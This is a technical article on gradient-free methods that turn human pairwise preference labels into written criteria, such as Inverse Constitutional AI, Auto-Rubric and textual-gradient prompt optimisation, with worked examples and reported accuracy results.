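# Gradient-free search over textual criteria that explain human judgements

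## Preference labels, written criteria and the search problem

Gradient-free search over textual criteria is a family of methods for turning records of human choices into written rules. The records are pairwise preference data, in which a person reads a prompt and two responses, usually from language models, and marks the better one. Developers collect this data mostly for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind the success of ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the technique in three steps. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, fit a "reward model" to human preferences, and then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. Public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena also use pairwise preference data to rank models.

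A preference label records a choice but not the reason for it. This matters because people don't always choose for reasons worth imitating. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Kaufmann et al., 2025) cites earlier findings that annotators sometimes prefer an assertive answer to a truthful one, or a grammatical answer to an accurate one. A model trained on those choices can learn the same preferences without anyone noticing. Gradient-free search over textual criteria therefore tries to recover the reasons as sentences. Language models propose criteria and apply them to the recorded pairs, and the method keeps the criteria that reproduce what people chose. No model's weights change.

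### One pair and its possible reasons

Findeis and colleagues give a small example in which the prompt is "Can you help me?" One response agrees grudgingly and includes the warning "don't expect me to jump through hoops for you". The preferred response is "Of course! How can I assist you?" It is politer, which could explain the preference, but it is also shorter, avoids slang, and contains a question and an exclamation mark. "Select the shorter response" predicts this choice as well as "select the politer response" does.

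The true reason for this label is known because Findeis and colleagues constructed the pair. They prompted a language model for a rude, lazy reply and an ordinary one, and set the label by a rule that polite answers beat impolite ones. The rule for another of their pairs, to prefer cats to dogs, is harder to guess. Both texts in that pair are comic stories about a human and a pet. In the preferred story a cat knocks over a stack of plates, and in the other a dog drags its owner after a squirrel and ends up in a puddle. A sensible reader who saw only the stories and the label would guess that somebody found the first one funnier.

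More labels help only if they cover pairs in which the candidate reasons favour different responses. If the polite response is also the shorter one in every pair, we cannot tell from any number of labels whether people preferred it for its politeness or its brevity.

A *preference label* records which of two responses to the same prompt a person preferred. A *criterion* is one natural-language statement of what makes a response better (Findeis and colleagues call it a principle). A *rubric* is a set of criteria, sometimes with weights or an order, and a rubric meant to summarise a whole dataset is also called a constitution. A *judge* is a language model prompted to score responses or to choose between them.

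"Rubric" comes from educational measurement, and some writers use it more strictly. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) require a rubric to be explicit, organised, divisible into independent units, and open to reproducible checking. They distinguish holistic rubrics, which yield one overall judgement, from analytic ones, which score several dimensions, and atomic ones, which consist of yes-or-no propositions. The search methods often produce only a flat list of comparative sentences that begin "Select the response that...". The items on such a list may not be independent or checkable, so both properties need to be tested.

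### The usual route: fitting a reward model

The standard way to learn from preference labels involves no criteria at all. It rests on the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which gives each response a numerical score and derives the probability of a choice from the difference between two scores. For a prompt $x$ and responses $A$ and $B$,

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

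Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Adding the same constant to both scores does not change the probability.

An ordinary reward model is a neural network $r_\theta$, typically a language model whose last layer outputs a single number. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to minimise the average, over all labelled pairs, of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big),$$

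where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. If the network scores the preferred response 2 ahead, the loss is 0.13; if it scores it 2 behind, the loss is 2.13. The derivative of the loss with respect to the lead is $-(1-\sigma(\text{lead}))$, which comes to −0.12 in the first case and −0.88 in the second, so the pairs that the network ranks wrongly pull hardest on the weights. Every step from $\theta$ to the loss is smooth enough to differentiate, and gradient descent can therefore adjust all the weights at once, each in the direction that lowers the loss. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes this as the default objective for reward modelling on pairwise data.

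*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions behind the formula: preferences are transitive, a single number for each item determines them, only the difference between the two numbers matters, and pairs are independent of one another and of who labelled them. Real data often violate these assumptions. If one annotator loves bulleted lists and another hates them, the fitted score is a compromise that doesn't describe either annotator's preferences.

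Even if all four assumptions held, a reward model's scores would not explain why people prefer one reply to another. The model might well score the willing reply to "Can you help me?" 2 points above the grudging one, but that gap doesn't show whether politeness or brevity made the difference.

### The search objective

Findeis and colleagues keep the labels and replace the weights with text. Write $y_i$ for the recorded label on pair $i$, and $J(x_i, A_i, B_i; c)$ for the response that a judge picks after it reads the rubric $c$. The problem is to find

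$$c^{*} = \arg\max_{c \,:\, |c| \le n} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,J(x_i, A_i, B_i; c) = y_i\,\big],$$

where $|c|$ is the number of criteria and the bracket equals 1 when the judge matches the label and 0 when it doesn't. In words: among all rubrics of at most $n$ criteria, choose the one under which the judge agrees most often with the people. The bound on length does real work. Without it a rubric could grow a special rule for every pair, agree with everything and summarise nothing. Findeis and colleagues used five criteria in most of their experiments, while Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, settled on thirty.

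The objective includes the judge, so a high value of the sum is not entirely due to $c$. On AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons of responses to instructions, Findeis and colleagues found that GPT-4o reproduced about 73% of the test labels without a rubric. The sensible baseline is therefore the same judge without the rubric, since 50%, the accuracy of a coin toss, is too easy to beat. The maximum also need not be unique. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that quite different rubrics may fit the same labels equally well, and the five readings of "Can you help me?" are a small example of this problem.

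### Why the objective has no usable derivative

Gradient descent needs small steps, such as changing a weight from 0.731 to 0.732 and checking whether the loss falls. A written criterion such as "select the politer response" can't be adjusted by such a small amount. It can only be changed into a different sentence, and changing one word may reverse the meaning or leave it the same.

The output is also discrete. A judge that answers A or B adds 1 to the sum if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't, so the objective is flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps. In *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) start with the log-probability of each label given the rubric, the analogue of the reward model's loss. But their judge outputs binary decisions rather than calibrated probabilities, so they count correct decisions instead. The count is cruder, since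 a judge that barely favours the right answer scores the same as one that is certain.

Access is a further obstacle, because many judges run on a company's servers, where a researcher can send and receive text but cannot inspect the weights needed to compute a derivative. Findeis and colleagues discuss a concurrent method by Kostolansky and Manyika (2024) that scores a criterion by how probable it makes the correct label. They think this may be less noisy than counting sampled answers, but some commercial interfaces do not provide the probabilities it requires. They suggest this may be why Kostolansky and Manyika used Llama-2-7b, a comparatively weak open model.

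If the judge is an open model, a derivative does exist. The model converts each word fragment into a vector, and the probability of a label can be differentiated with respect to those vectors. Researchers have used this approach to steer models with "virtual tokens" that are not in the vocabulary. But the optimized vectors may not correspond to any words, so they may not provide the readable rubric that the search is meant to find.

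Testing every possible rubric would take too many judge calls. Suppose a language model has already written 400 candidate criteria, the number that Clifford and colleagues generated per dataset in their baseline runs. There are about 83 billion ways to choose five of them, and testing each choice takes one judge call per labelled pair. The measurements are also noisy. When Clifford and colleagues ran the same model twice on the same criteria, its two answers about which response a criterion favoured agreed only about 80% of the time. A search therefore has to propose candidates, score them on some labels, keep or alter the better ones, and repeat as far as the budget allows.

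### Proposer, annotator model and executor

Clifford and colleagues split this work into three roles. The *proposer*, which they call the discoverer, writes candidate criteria and, in some methods, rewrites them. The *annotator model* takes a criterion and a pair and returns a vote of A, B, or not applicable. The *executor* turns a rubric into a final verdict on each pair. It can be a judge that reads the whole rubric, or a rule that combines the votes without a language model, such as a majority count. A single language model can fill all three roles under different prompts.

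A list of criteria is incomplete without an executor, because it doesn't specify what to do when two criteria conflict or none applies. Findeis and colleagues instruct their judge to follow the criteria where they apply and to choose at random where they don't, but they note that, with the prompt used for AlpacaEval, the judge fills gaps in the criteria with what it has learned about human preferences.

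The *coverage* of a criterion is the share of pairs on which its vote is something other than "not applicable". Its *accuracy* is the share of those covered pairs on which the vote matches the label. *Reconstruction accuracy* is the share of all labels that the executor reproduces when given the rubric. When the executor is a judge, this is the quantity inside the search objective.

This example uses five pairs and three criteria. The first pair is the two replies to "Can you help me?", with the grudging reply as A, and the votes on the other pairs are invented. The majority vote breaks ties in favour of A, as Clifford and colleagues do. The priority vote follows the most accurate criterion that applies.

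| Pair | Label | "Politer" | "Shorter" | "More specific" | Majority vote | Priority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B | B | n/a | B | B |
| 2 | A | n/a | B | A | A (tie) | A |
| 3 | A | A | A | B | A | A |
| 4 | B | n/a | A | B | A (tie) | B |
| 5 | A | n/a | B | A | A (tie) | A |

"Politer" has a coverage of 40% and an accuracy of 100%. "Shorter" has a coverage of 100% but an accuracy of 40%, which is worse than chance. "More specific" has a coverage of 80% and an accuracy of 75%. With the same criteria and votes, the majority vote reproduces four of the five labels and the priority vote reproduces all five. Xie and colleagues also define a criterion's *contribution* as the accuracy of the full rubric minus its accuracy with that criterion removed. Under the majority vote, the contribution of "shorter" is −20 percentage points, because removing it raises the rubric's accuracy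 from 80% to 100%.

The priority vote's perfect score is suspect, however, because the same five labels were used to decide which criterion ranks highest and to test the vote. Testing on *held-out data* guards against this. These are labels used only for the final measurement, and not for proposing, selecting or rewriting criteria or fitting the executor. For each run on AlpacaEval, Findeis and colleagues drew 65 pairs for the search and a separate 65 for the test. Clifford and colleagues searched on 520 pairs from the same dataset and tested on 128. For each of their other two datasets, they searched on 800 and tested on 400.

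Sometimes there are too few labels to hold any out for testing. Findeis and colleagues had nine and twelve labels for two individual users of Chatbot Arena, and they used the same labels to search for criteria and to score them. They justify this by saying that they aimed to explain those particular labels. That is reasonable, but the resulting scores are no evidence that the criteria would predict a user's next choice.

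### What "gradient-free" excludes

"Gradient-free" describes only the search, which neither computes a derivative through the text of the criteria nor changes any model's weights while it runs. Xie and colleagues call their method "training-free" in this sense because it relies on inference alone. A method that trains a model to write rubrics, for instance by treating the rubric as an unobserved cause of the label, falls outside the definition even though its output is also text.

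"Gradient-free" describes only the search, not the earlier training of the models it uses. Developers trained every language model in these pipelines by gradient descent, often on human preferences. Findeis and colleagues think that the preferences in AlpacaEval are probably close to those on which their models had already been fine-tuned. Much of the information about human taste that a gradient-free method uses therefore came from gradient training, and the search only selects which parts of it to put into words for a given dataset.

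Gradient-free search can still use plenty of mathematics. Findeis and colleagues convert candidate criteria into vectors and cluster them to discard near-duplicates, which requires no differentiation. A proposer may also revise its criteria in response to a written critique of its errors. Some papers call such a critique a "textual gradient", although no derivative is computed.

Fitting numerical weights to fixed criteria is a separate step from the search, and it may well use derivatives. Go and colleagues (2024), whose work Findeis and colleagues discuss, scored responses on 13 predetermined features and fitted a regression to weight them. Clifford and colleagues trained decision trees on the annotator model's votes, and also LightGBM, a "gradient-boosted" ensemble of trees. These methods leave the wording of the criteria unchanged, so any accuracy gained comes from combining the same criteria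 better and is not evidence that the search found better ones.

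## Proposing many criteria and selecting a few

The most direct way to search is to have a language model write far more criteria than the rubric can hold, test them against the labels, and discard most of them. Findeis and colleagues introduced an algorithm of this kind, Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI), in a paper of the same name. The algorithm never rewrites a criterion, so the rubric's quality is limited by the pool of candidates and the rule for choosing among them. Later researchers have tried to improve both.

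### Inverse Constitutional AI, step by step

The proposer receives one labelled pair at a time and generates possible reasons for the annotator's choice. Each reason must begin "Select the response that" and contain at most ten words. Findeis and colleagues used two prompts for every pair, because in early trials it was difficult to get a varied set from a single prompt. The first is a neutral request for likely reasons. The second describes the annotator as looking for bad samples and requests rules that would help find them. The second prompt matters when annotators reward something that a language model would treat as a fault. For example, if the annotator chose a rude reply, the neutral prompt might well produce a criterion about brevity. The second prompt is more likely to produce "Select the response that lacks enthusiasm", which appears in one of the published rubrics.

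Because the proposer handles each pair separately, it writes many near-copies of the same criterion. An embedding model turns each criterion into a vector, so that criteria with similar meanings lie close together. The k-means algorithm then groups the vectors into $k$ clusters, each centred on its own average. ICAI keeps one randomly chosen criterion from each cluster, which saves money because the annotator model has to test every remaining criterion on every pair. But Findeis and colleagues warn that with too few clusters, good criteria may never be tested.

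The annotator model next votes on a batch of criteria for each pair of responses. Batching saves compute because the model reads the two long responses only once per batch. Its vote on one criterion might affect its vote on the next, but Findeis and colleagues expect this effect to be small when the question is which of two responses fits a criterion better.

ICAI then discards criteria with a coverage below 10% and criteria that don't help to reproduce the labels. It ranks the rest by their *net votes*, the number of correct votes minus the number of incorrect ones. A criterion with coverage $v$ and accuracy $a$ on $N$ pairs has

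$$\text{net votes} = N\,v\,(2a-1),$$

so the ranking trades breadth against reliability. Two criteria from a study of biases that Findeis and colleagues ran with GPT-4o-mini illustrate the trade. On AlpacaEval, a preference for numbered lists applied to only 12% of pairs but was right on 73% of them, a net of 5.7 votes per 100 pairs. A preference for overly lengthy responses applied to 80% of pairs and was right on 52%, a net of 3.5. On Chatbot Arena the order reverses. Lists applied to 46% of pairs with 62% accuracy, which nets 11.2 votes per 100 pairs, while length applied to 97% with 57% accuracy and nets 13.8.

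The $n$ highest-ranked criteria become the rubric. An optional last step clusters the top of the ranking again and keeps the best criterion from each cluster, so that paraphrases of one idea don't fill the list.

### Recovering rules that the researchers wrote

Findeis and colleagues first ran ICAI on three synthetic datasets of 30 pairs each, with ten pairs for each of three rules. The rules in the "orthogonal" set favour cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon ice cream over raspberry, preferences on which people and models should have no strong shared view. In the "aligned" set, the preferred answers are the truthful, helpful or polite ones, and the "unaligned" set is the same data with every label flipped. GPT-3.5-Turbo filled all the roles, and the results are averages over six runs.

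With the rubric, the judge reproduced 87% of the orthogonal labels, up from 38% without it. On the unaligned set, the rubric raised the score from 0% to 84%. On the aligned set, it lowered the score from 100% to 92%, because the judge already applied the rules without the rubric, which summarized them imperfectly. These scores come from the same 30 pairs that the proposer was given, so they show that ICAI can turn a pattern in the labels into text that a judge can use, but not whether the text works on new pairs.

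The best rubric on the orthogonal set contains two criteria that favour blue, although the paper gives the rule as green over blue. That rubric reproduced 29 of the 30 labels, which would hardly be possible if ten of them favoured green. The appendix also lists the variants of each prompt as cat then dog, lemon then raspberry, and blue then green. The labels probably favoured blue, and the paper states the rule backwards. If so, ICAI recovered the actual rule from the data even though the paper described it wrongly, which demonstrates the method better than the planned test would have.

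On the orthogonal set, longer rubrics reproduced more of the labels: 52% with one criterion, 75% with three, 87% with five and 90% with ten. Three criteria can cover three rules only if the selection picks exactly one good criterion for each, so a few extra criteria make the rubric more likely to cover every rule.

### Real labels, original and flipped

In AlpacaEval, four annotators judged each pair, and Findeis and colleagues took the majority choice, breaking ties at random. GPT-4o wrote and tested criteria on the 65 search pairs, and a judge then applied the best five to the 65 test pairs. They repeated this with flipped labels, and later ran the flipped version on the full dataset, with 324 pairs for the search and 324 for the test. For each experiment, the table gives the share of labels reproduced, averaged over six runs.

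| Labels | Pairs (search / test) | Judge | No rubric | With rubric | No rubric, answers reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, orthogonal | 30 / same 30 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 38% | 87% | 62% |
| Synthetic, aligned | 30 / same 30 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 100% | 92% | 0% |
| Synthetic, unaligned | 30 / same 30 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0% | 84% | 100% |
| AlpacaEval, original | 65 / 65 | GPT-4o | 73% | 68% | 28% |
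| AlpacaEval, original | 65 / 65 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 65% | 67% | 33% |
| AlpacaEval, flipped | 65 / 65 | GPT-4o | 27% | 66% | 72% |
| AlpacaEval, flipped | 65 / 65 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 36% | 39% | 67% |
| AlpacaEval, flipped | 324 / 324 | GPT-4o | 34% | 61% | – |
| AlpacaEval, flipped | 324 / 324 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 46% | 54% | – |

The original labels are a poor test of the criteria because GPT-4o's judgements already match most of the annotators' preferences without a rubric. A judge that scores 68% might be following the rubric or mostly ignoring it. Findeis and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o does slightly worse with a rubric because it focuses on five short sentences and misses finer distinctions it would otherwise have made.

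Flipping the labels shows whether agreement comes from the rubric or from the judge's own preferences. With flipped labels, those preferences give the wrong answer on most pairs, so the judge would score around 27% if it ignored the rubric. The rise to 66% must therefore come from the rubric's text. The larger run gives a similar result, with 61% agreement against 34% for the default judge, which has no rubric.

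But an easy way to match flipped labels is to do the opposite of whatever seems right. As the last column of the table shows, reversing every answer GPT-4o gives without a rubric matches 72% of the flipped labels, more than the rubric achieves. In the larger run, reversal would match about 66%, compared with the rubric's 61%. A rubric could therefore get most of its score just by stating that the worse response wins.

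Findeis and colleagues suspect that a few criteria that go against the model's usual preferences may push it into an "opposite persona", making it pick the worse response even on pairs that none of the criteria cover. The best of the flipped rubrics would certainly encourage that, since its criteria favour less engaging language and "incorrect or nonsensical logic". The experiment is therefore good evidence that GPT-4o will follow written criteria that it would normally reject, but much weaker evidence that those criteria capture the particular tastes of AlpacaEval's annotators.

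Swapping rubrics between groups of people tests whether a rubric captures preferences particular to one group. Findeis and colleagues did this with two groups of annotators from PRISM, a dataset of conversations with people from many countries. For the first group, they used 30 pairs of responses in which its members had preferred the model Mistral-7b. The group's own rubric reproduced 77% of these choices, compared with 58% with no rubric and 50% with the other group's rubric. The second group disliked Llama-2-7b. Over 80 pairs, its own rubric reproduced 61% of its choices, compared with 57% with no rubric and 38% with the first group's rubric.

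The rubrics clearly differ in content. But Mistral-7b wrote the winning response in every pair from the first group, so that group's rubric, which mostly asks for concision, may describe the model's style as much as the group's taste. The same swap between two individual users of Chatbot Arena shows almost nothing. On average, a personal rubric gained about one label out of twelve for one user and half a label out of nine for the other, compared with no rubric.

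These results all come from old models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and a version of GPT-4o from May 2024. GPT-3.5-Turbo's failure to follow the flipped criteria may not carry over to current judges, and it was not typical even then. When Findeis and colleagues gave one of GPT-4o's flipped rubrics to Claude-3-Opus, its agreement with the labels rose from 24% to 59%. Clifford and colleagues later ran ICAI with six models, including the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini, and with rubrics of thirty criteria. Their judges reproduced between 60% and 68% of the test labels on the original AlpacaEval data, no better than GPT-4o with five criteria. A rubric has the least room to help on those original labels, so it remains unclear how much newer models would gain on labels that go against their preferences.

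### How much the testing step matters

Findeis and colleagues also removed parts of the algorithm one at a time. When they replaced testing and filtering with a random draw from the clustered candidates, agreement fell from 87% to 52% on the orthogonal set, from 84% to 31% on the unaligned set, and from 66% to 41% on flipped AlpacaEval labels. This suggests that a language model's guesses about why someone chose a response are unreliable until they are tested against other labels.

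Removing the deduplication steps lowered agreement from 87% to 80% on the orthogonal set but raised it from 66% to 70% on flipped AlpacaEval. The orthogonal set has three unrelated rules, so a rubric whose five criteria all cover one rule will miss the other two. On the flipped labels, repeating a criterion may help overcome the judge's tendency to disagree with them, which fits the idea of an opposite persona.

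The testing step is limited by its small sample of 65 pairs. In the best rubric for the original AlpacaEval labels, the top criterion was "Select the response that includes redundant information". The bias study tested an almost identical criterion on all 648 pairs. It applied to 7% of them and was right on 45% of those, slightly below chance. A different model cast the votes in that study, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a criterion that just clears the 10% coverage filter on 65 pairs is judged on only seven votes, and in a large pool of candidates, a few will do well by luck.

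### Choosing criteria that work together

Ranking criteria by net votes treats each one as if it would be used alone, but the most useful addition to a rubric depends on what the rubric already contains. In an example with eight labelled pairs and three criteria, P1 and P2 both give the right answer on pairs 1–5, the wrong answer on pair 6 and no answer on pairs 7 and 8. P3 gives the right answer on pairs 6–8 and no answer on the others.

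| Pairs | P1 | P2 | P3 | Majority of P1 and P2 | Majority of P1 and P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | right | right | silent | right | right |
| 6 | wrong | wrong | right | wrong | tie |
| 7–8 | silent | silent | right | no votes | right |

P1 and P2 have four net votes each, and P3 has three. If the rubric has room for two criteria, ranking by net votes picks P1 and P2. Together they get five pairs right, the same number as P1 alone, so including P2 doesn't improve the rubric.

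*Greedy selection* builds the set one criterion at a time, at each step adding the one that gives the whole set the highest accuracy. Clifford and colleagues use a version that measures accuracy by majority vote. In the example, it starts with P1, which gets five pairs right (P2 would do equally well). Adding P2 leaves the score at five, while adding P3 raises it to seven, with a tie on pair 6, so greedy selection picks P1 and P3.

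The procedure takes little compute once the annotator model has voted. Choosing 30 criteria from 100, as Clifford and colleagues did in their ICAI runs, takes 2,565 trial sets, and each trial recounts stored votes without calling a model. But the procedure never removes a criterion it has chosen, so it may miss a better set whose criteria add little until all of them are included.

Clifford and colleagues considered guiding selection by priority vote, in which the most accurate applicable criterion decides, but chose a majority vote. Under a priority vote, selection tends to fill gaps with near-copies of existing criteria that happen to apply to a few extra pairs. A majority vote also rewards criteria that disagree with the existing ones where those are wrong, as P3 does on pair 6.

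On real data, greedy selection's gain in accuracy did not carry over to the test labels, evidently because part of what it learned from the training labels was noise. Over three datasets and six models, greedy selection reached 70.5% by majority vote on the training labels, while ranking by net votes reached 66.8%. On the test labels, greedy selection scored 61.5% and ranking 62.7%, a gap within the margin of error. When a judge read the rubrics instead of counting votes, the test scores were 64.5% for greedy selection and 64.1% for ranking.

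Clifford and colleagues still prefer greedy selection because its rubrics are less repetitive. In one list of ten criteria chosen by net votes, from a run that also used their rewriting procedure, five are variations on the advice to give specific examples or details. A reader would learn more from ten different criteria, even if the two lists predicted equally well. But their evidence for this benefit comes from inspecting example lists, and they acknowledge that redundancy and readability are hard to measure.

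### Auto-Rubric: check each pair, then maximise variety

In Auto-Rubric, a method by Xie and colleagues, a proposer writes a small rubric for one pair of responses, and a judge applies it to the same pair. If the judge picks the response the annotator rejected, the proposer revises the rubric and the judge tries again, up to ten times. Rubrics from all the pairs go into a common pool.

This loop usually succeeds. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, 86% of first drafts led the judge to the recorded choice, and about 96% did so after nine rounds. On UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the scores behind the labels, the share rose from 94% to 99%. In Xie and colleagues' comparison, checking made revision reliable. Revising with a check improved the final judge on both benchmarks, whereas revising without one improved it on one and slightly harmed it on the other.

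But a rubric can pass Auto-Rubric's check, which covers a single pair, and still be wrong about why the annotator chose one response over the other. For the two replies to "Can you help me?", "select the shorter response" passes immediately. Xie and colleagues say that ICAI often lacks verification, which seems unfair. ICAI doesn't check a criterion against the pair it came from before clustering, but it tests every criterion that survives clustering on all the training pairs. That test would reveal whether a preference for short responses was wrong about the other pairs.

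The pool then needs thinning. Auto-Rubric does this with the *coding rate*, a quantity from information theory that measures roughly how much information it takes to record a set of vectors to within a given error. As in ICAI, an embedding model supplies a vector for each criterion. For a set of $m$ criteria, let $G$ be the $m \times m$ table of similarities, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the dot product of vectors $i$ and $j$. The coding rate is

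$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\log\det\!\left(I_m + \frac{G}{m\,\varepsilon^{2}}\right),$$

where $I_m$ is the identity matrix and $\varepsilon$ is the error allowed, which Xie and colleagues set to 0.5. The determinant is large when the vectors point in many different directions and small when they bunch together.

The following small examples use vectors of length 1 and natural logarithms. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

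| Set of criteria | Coding rate |
|---|---|
| One criterion | 0.80 |
| The same criterion twice | 0.80 |
| Two criteria with similarity 0.8 | 0.93 |
| Two unrelated criteria | 1.10 |
| Two unrelated criteria and a copy of one of them | 1.07 |

When the set has only one criterion, adding an exact copy leaves the coding rate unchanged, adding a similar criterion raises it a little, and adding an unrelated one raises it most. In the last row, the copy lowers the coding rate because the division by $m$ shrinks the weight of every vector as the set grows, and the copy adds too little new direction to make up for that.

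Auto-Rubric maximises the coding rate greedily, at each step adding the criterion that raises it most. It processes the data in batches of ten pairs. After each batch, it combines the new criteria with those it has already kept and reruns the selection. It stops when the gain falls below 0.002 for two batches in a row. On HelpSteer3, it stopped after 70 pairs with about 60 criteria. A final step grouped these under five headings, such as "Clarity & Structured Presentation".

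Xie and colleagues say they aim to choose the subset of the pool that reproduces the most labels, but the formula in the compression step doesn't use labels and rewards diverse embeddings instead. Accuracy matters only in the earlier check on one pair.

Annotation errors and opposite criteria could both cause problems. If an annotator clicks the wrong button, the proposer will keep revising its rubric until it agrees with the mistaken label. The resulting criterion will probably be unlike the others, and the coding rate favours such criteria. Opposites such as "select the shorter response" and "select the longer response" share nearly all their words and are about the same thing, so an embedding model may well place them close together. The compression step would then treat one of them as redundant, regardless of which one the labels support.

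It is uncertain how often this happens in practice. Xie and colleagues found that selecting criteria by coding rate beat selecting them at random from the pool by 3.2 percentage points on one benchmark and 1.3 on another. Their ablation doesn't include the more informative comparison, which would select from the same pool by accuracy on the labels, using net votes or greedy majority voting. They did measure each of the five headings on held-out pairs, and accuracy ranged from 59% to 68%. Removing any one heading lowered accuracy by 3.7 to 7.1 points. So no heading is clearly harmful, but each covers many criteria, and a harmful criterion could go unnoticed among good ones.

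Xie and colleagues also argue from the early stop that a compact set of criteria governs human preferences, which would explain why new pairs soon stop adding variety. They cite the good benchmark scores of judges given these rubrics as support. But one model wrote all the candidates under much the same instructions, so the variety may have levelled off because the model began repeating itself. The coding rate can't distinguish this from a dataset in which a few reasons explain the preferences.

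### Widening the pool

If the proposer's tendencies limit the pool of criteria, the remedy is to prompt it in more varied ways, though the evidence for this is mixed. When Findeis and colleagues replaced their two prompts with a single neutral one, agreement fell from 84% to 63% on the unaligned synthetic set but barely changed on flipped AlpacaEval labels. They also showed the proposer five labelled pairs together and asked for ten criteria, which raised agreement on flipped AlpacaEval from 66% to 72% but lowered it on the unaligned synthetic set from 84% to 69%. A model given several pairs can identify what they have in common, but it may then miss reasons that matter in only one of them. They suggest combining the two kinds of prompt.

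Debate is a more elaborate way to get variety. Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic ICAI*, object that ICAI explains each choice in a single pass, although several interacting considerations may have produced it. For each comparison, their method stages a structured debate in which a language model plays different roles, or personas, that can defend different reasons for the same choice. The method derives criteria from these competing rationales and uses the criteria to guide either a language-model judge or a decision tree.

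*Democratic ICAI* uses preferences about creative writing, which suit a search for interacting reasons because a story may win on its plot despite its prose. It reports that debate uncovers deeper and more nuanced preference structure than ICAI alone, and gives a more coherent and reliable basis for guiding models. This result concerns the quality of the criteria and doesn't by itself imply higher reconstruction accuracy. A larger pool also gives poor criteria more chances to look good on a small set of labels. Better evidence that debate improves the search would be that its criteria reproduce more held-out labels than ICAI's do, when both methods use the same number of criteria and the same number of model calls.

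## Rewriting criteria from their errors: textual gradients

Inverse Constitutional AI can only keep a criterion unchanged or discard it, even if the criterion is nearly right, such as one that rewards detail but ignores requests for a short answer. Rewriting methods try to repair such criteria. They run a judge with the current rubric, collect the pairs where the judge disagrees with the labels, and have a language model write a critique of the errors. The proposer edits the rubric in response, and the method keeps the edit if the judge's score rises. Many papers call the critique a "textual gradient", by analogy with gradient descent.

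### One edit, worked through

Suppose the rubric is a single criterion, "Select the response that gives more detail". The eight invented pairs below each have a longer and a shorter response.

| Pair | Prompt | People preferred | "More detail" | "More detail, unless the user asks for a short answer" | "Shorter" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How do I poach an egg? | longer | right | right | wrong |
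| 2 | Explain how tides work. | longer | right | right | wrong |
| 3 | Plan a weekend in Lisbon. | longer | right | right | wrong |
| 4 | Why is my bread so dense? | longer | right | right | wrong |
| 5 | In a sentence or two, how do vaccines work? | longer | right | wrong | wrong |
| 6 | Capital of Australia? One word, please. | shorter | wrong | right | right |
| 7 | Summarise this email in one line. | shorter | wrong | right | right |
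| 8 | Thanks, that worked! | shorter | wrong | wrong | right |

The original criterion fails on pairs 6, 7 and 8. A model that reads those three pairs might write that the criterion rewards detail even when the user wants a brief answer. The proposer then adds the exception in the fifth column. The new criterion gets pairs 6 and 7 right but still fails on pair 8, where the user never asks for brevity. It also now fails on pair 5, where people liked the longer response even though the user asked for a brief one. The score rises from five to six out of eight, so the method keeps the edit.

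The same critique could have led the proposer to write "Select the shorter response". That criterion fixes all three errors but gets every other pair wrong, so it scores three. The method rejects it only because candidates are also scored on the pairs that the rubric already got right. Auto-Rubric's single-pair check would accept it for pair 6.

### ProTeGi, OPRO and TextGrad

Researchers developed this loop for prompts in general, and a rubric is one kind of prompt. *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method called ProTeGi. In each round it runs a prompt on 64 training examples and takes the errors in groups of four. For each group, a language model writes four critiques of the prompt, edits the prompt once per critique, and paraphrases each edit twice. ProTeGi scores a random eight of the resulting prompts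 and carries the best four candidates overall into the next round. Keeping several candidates from round to round is called beam search.

Scoring every candidate prompt on all the data would take too much compute, so ProTeGi treats selection as a multi-armed bandit problem, like choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. It tests candidates on random examples and runs most of the tests on those that look promising.

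Pryzant and colleagues tested ProTeGi with GPT-3.5-Turbo on four classification tasks, including hate speech and fake news. It raised scores by an average of 15.3% over the starting prompts. A beam of four prompts also beat a single prompt by 0.03 or 0.04 in F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, on the three tasks where they compared the two. They say the method turns vague task descriptions into more precise annotation instructions, which is close to what a search for criteria needs.

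OPRO (Yang et al., 2023) gives the proposer less information. It provides earlier prompts with their scores and asks for a new prompt that scores higher. In the example above, the proposer would receive the scores for "more detail" (five) and "shorter" (three), but not which pairs failed or why.

TextGrad (Yuksekgonul et al., 2024) extends the critique to systems that make several model calls in a row. It turns a critique of the final output into a critique of the step before, and so on back to the text being optimised. If it were applied to a rubric, a critique of the final verdict would become a critique of one of the annotator model's votes, and then of the wording of the criterion behind that vote. Lee, Boen and Finn (2025) point out that TextGrad bases each proposal only on the latest version of the text. Their method, *Feedback Descent*, also shows the proposer every earlier critique.

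### What a gradient has that a critique lacks

The gradient of a loss $L$ at weights $\theta$ is a vector, with both a direction and a size. If we move the weights a small distance against it, with step size $\alpha$, then

$$L(\theta-\alpha\nabla L)\;\approx\;L(\theta)-\alpha\,\lVert\nabla L\rVert^{2}.$$

The last term is never positive, so a small enough step lowers the loss unless the gradient is zero. The gradient over a dataset is the average of the gradients for its examples, which is why training on small random batches works.

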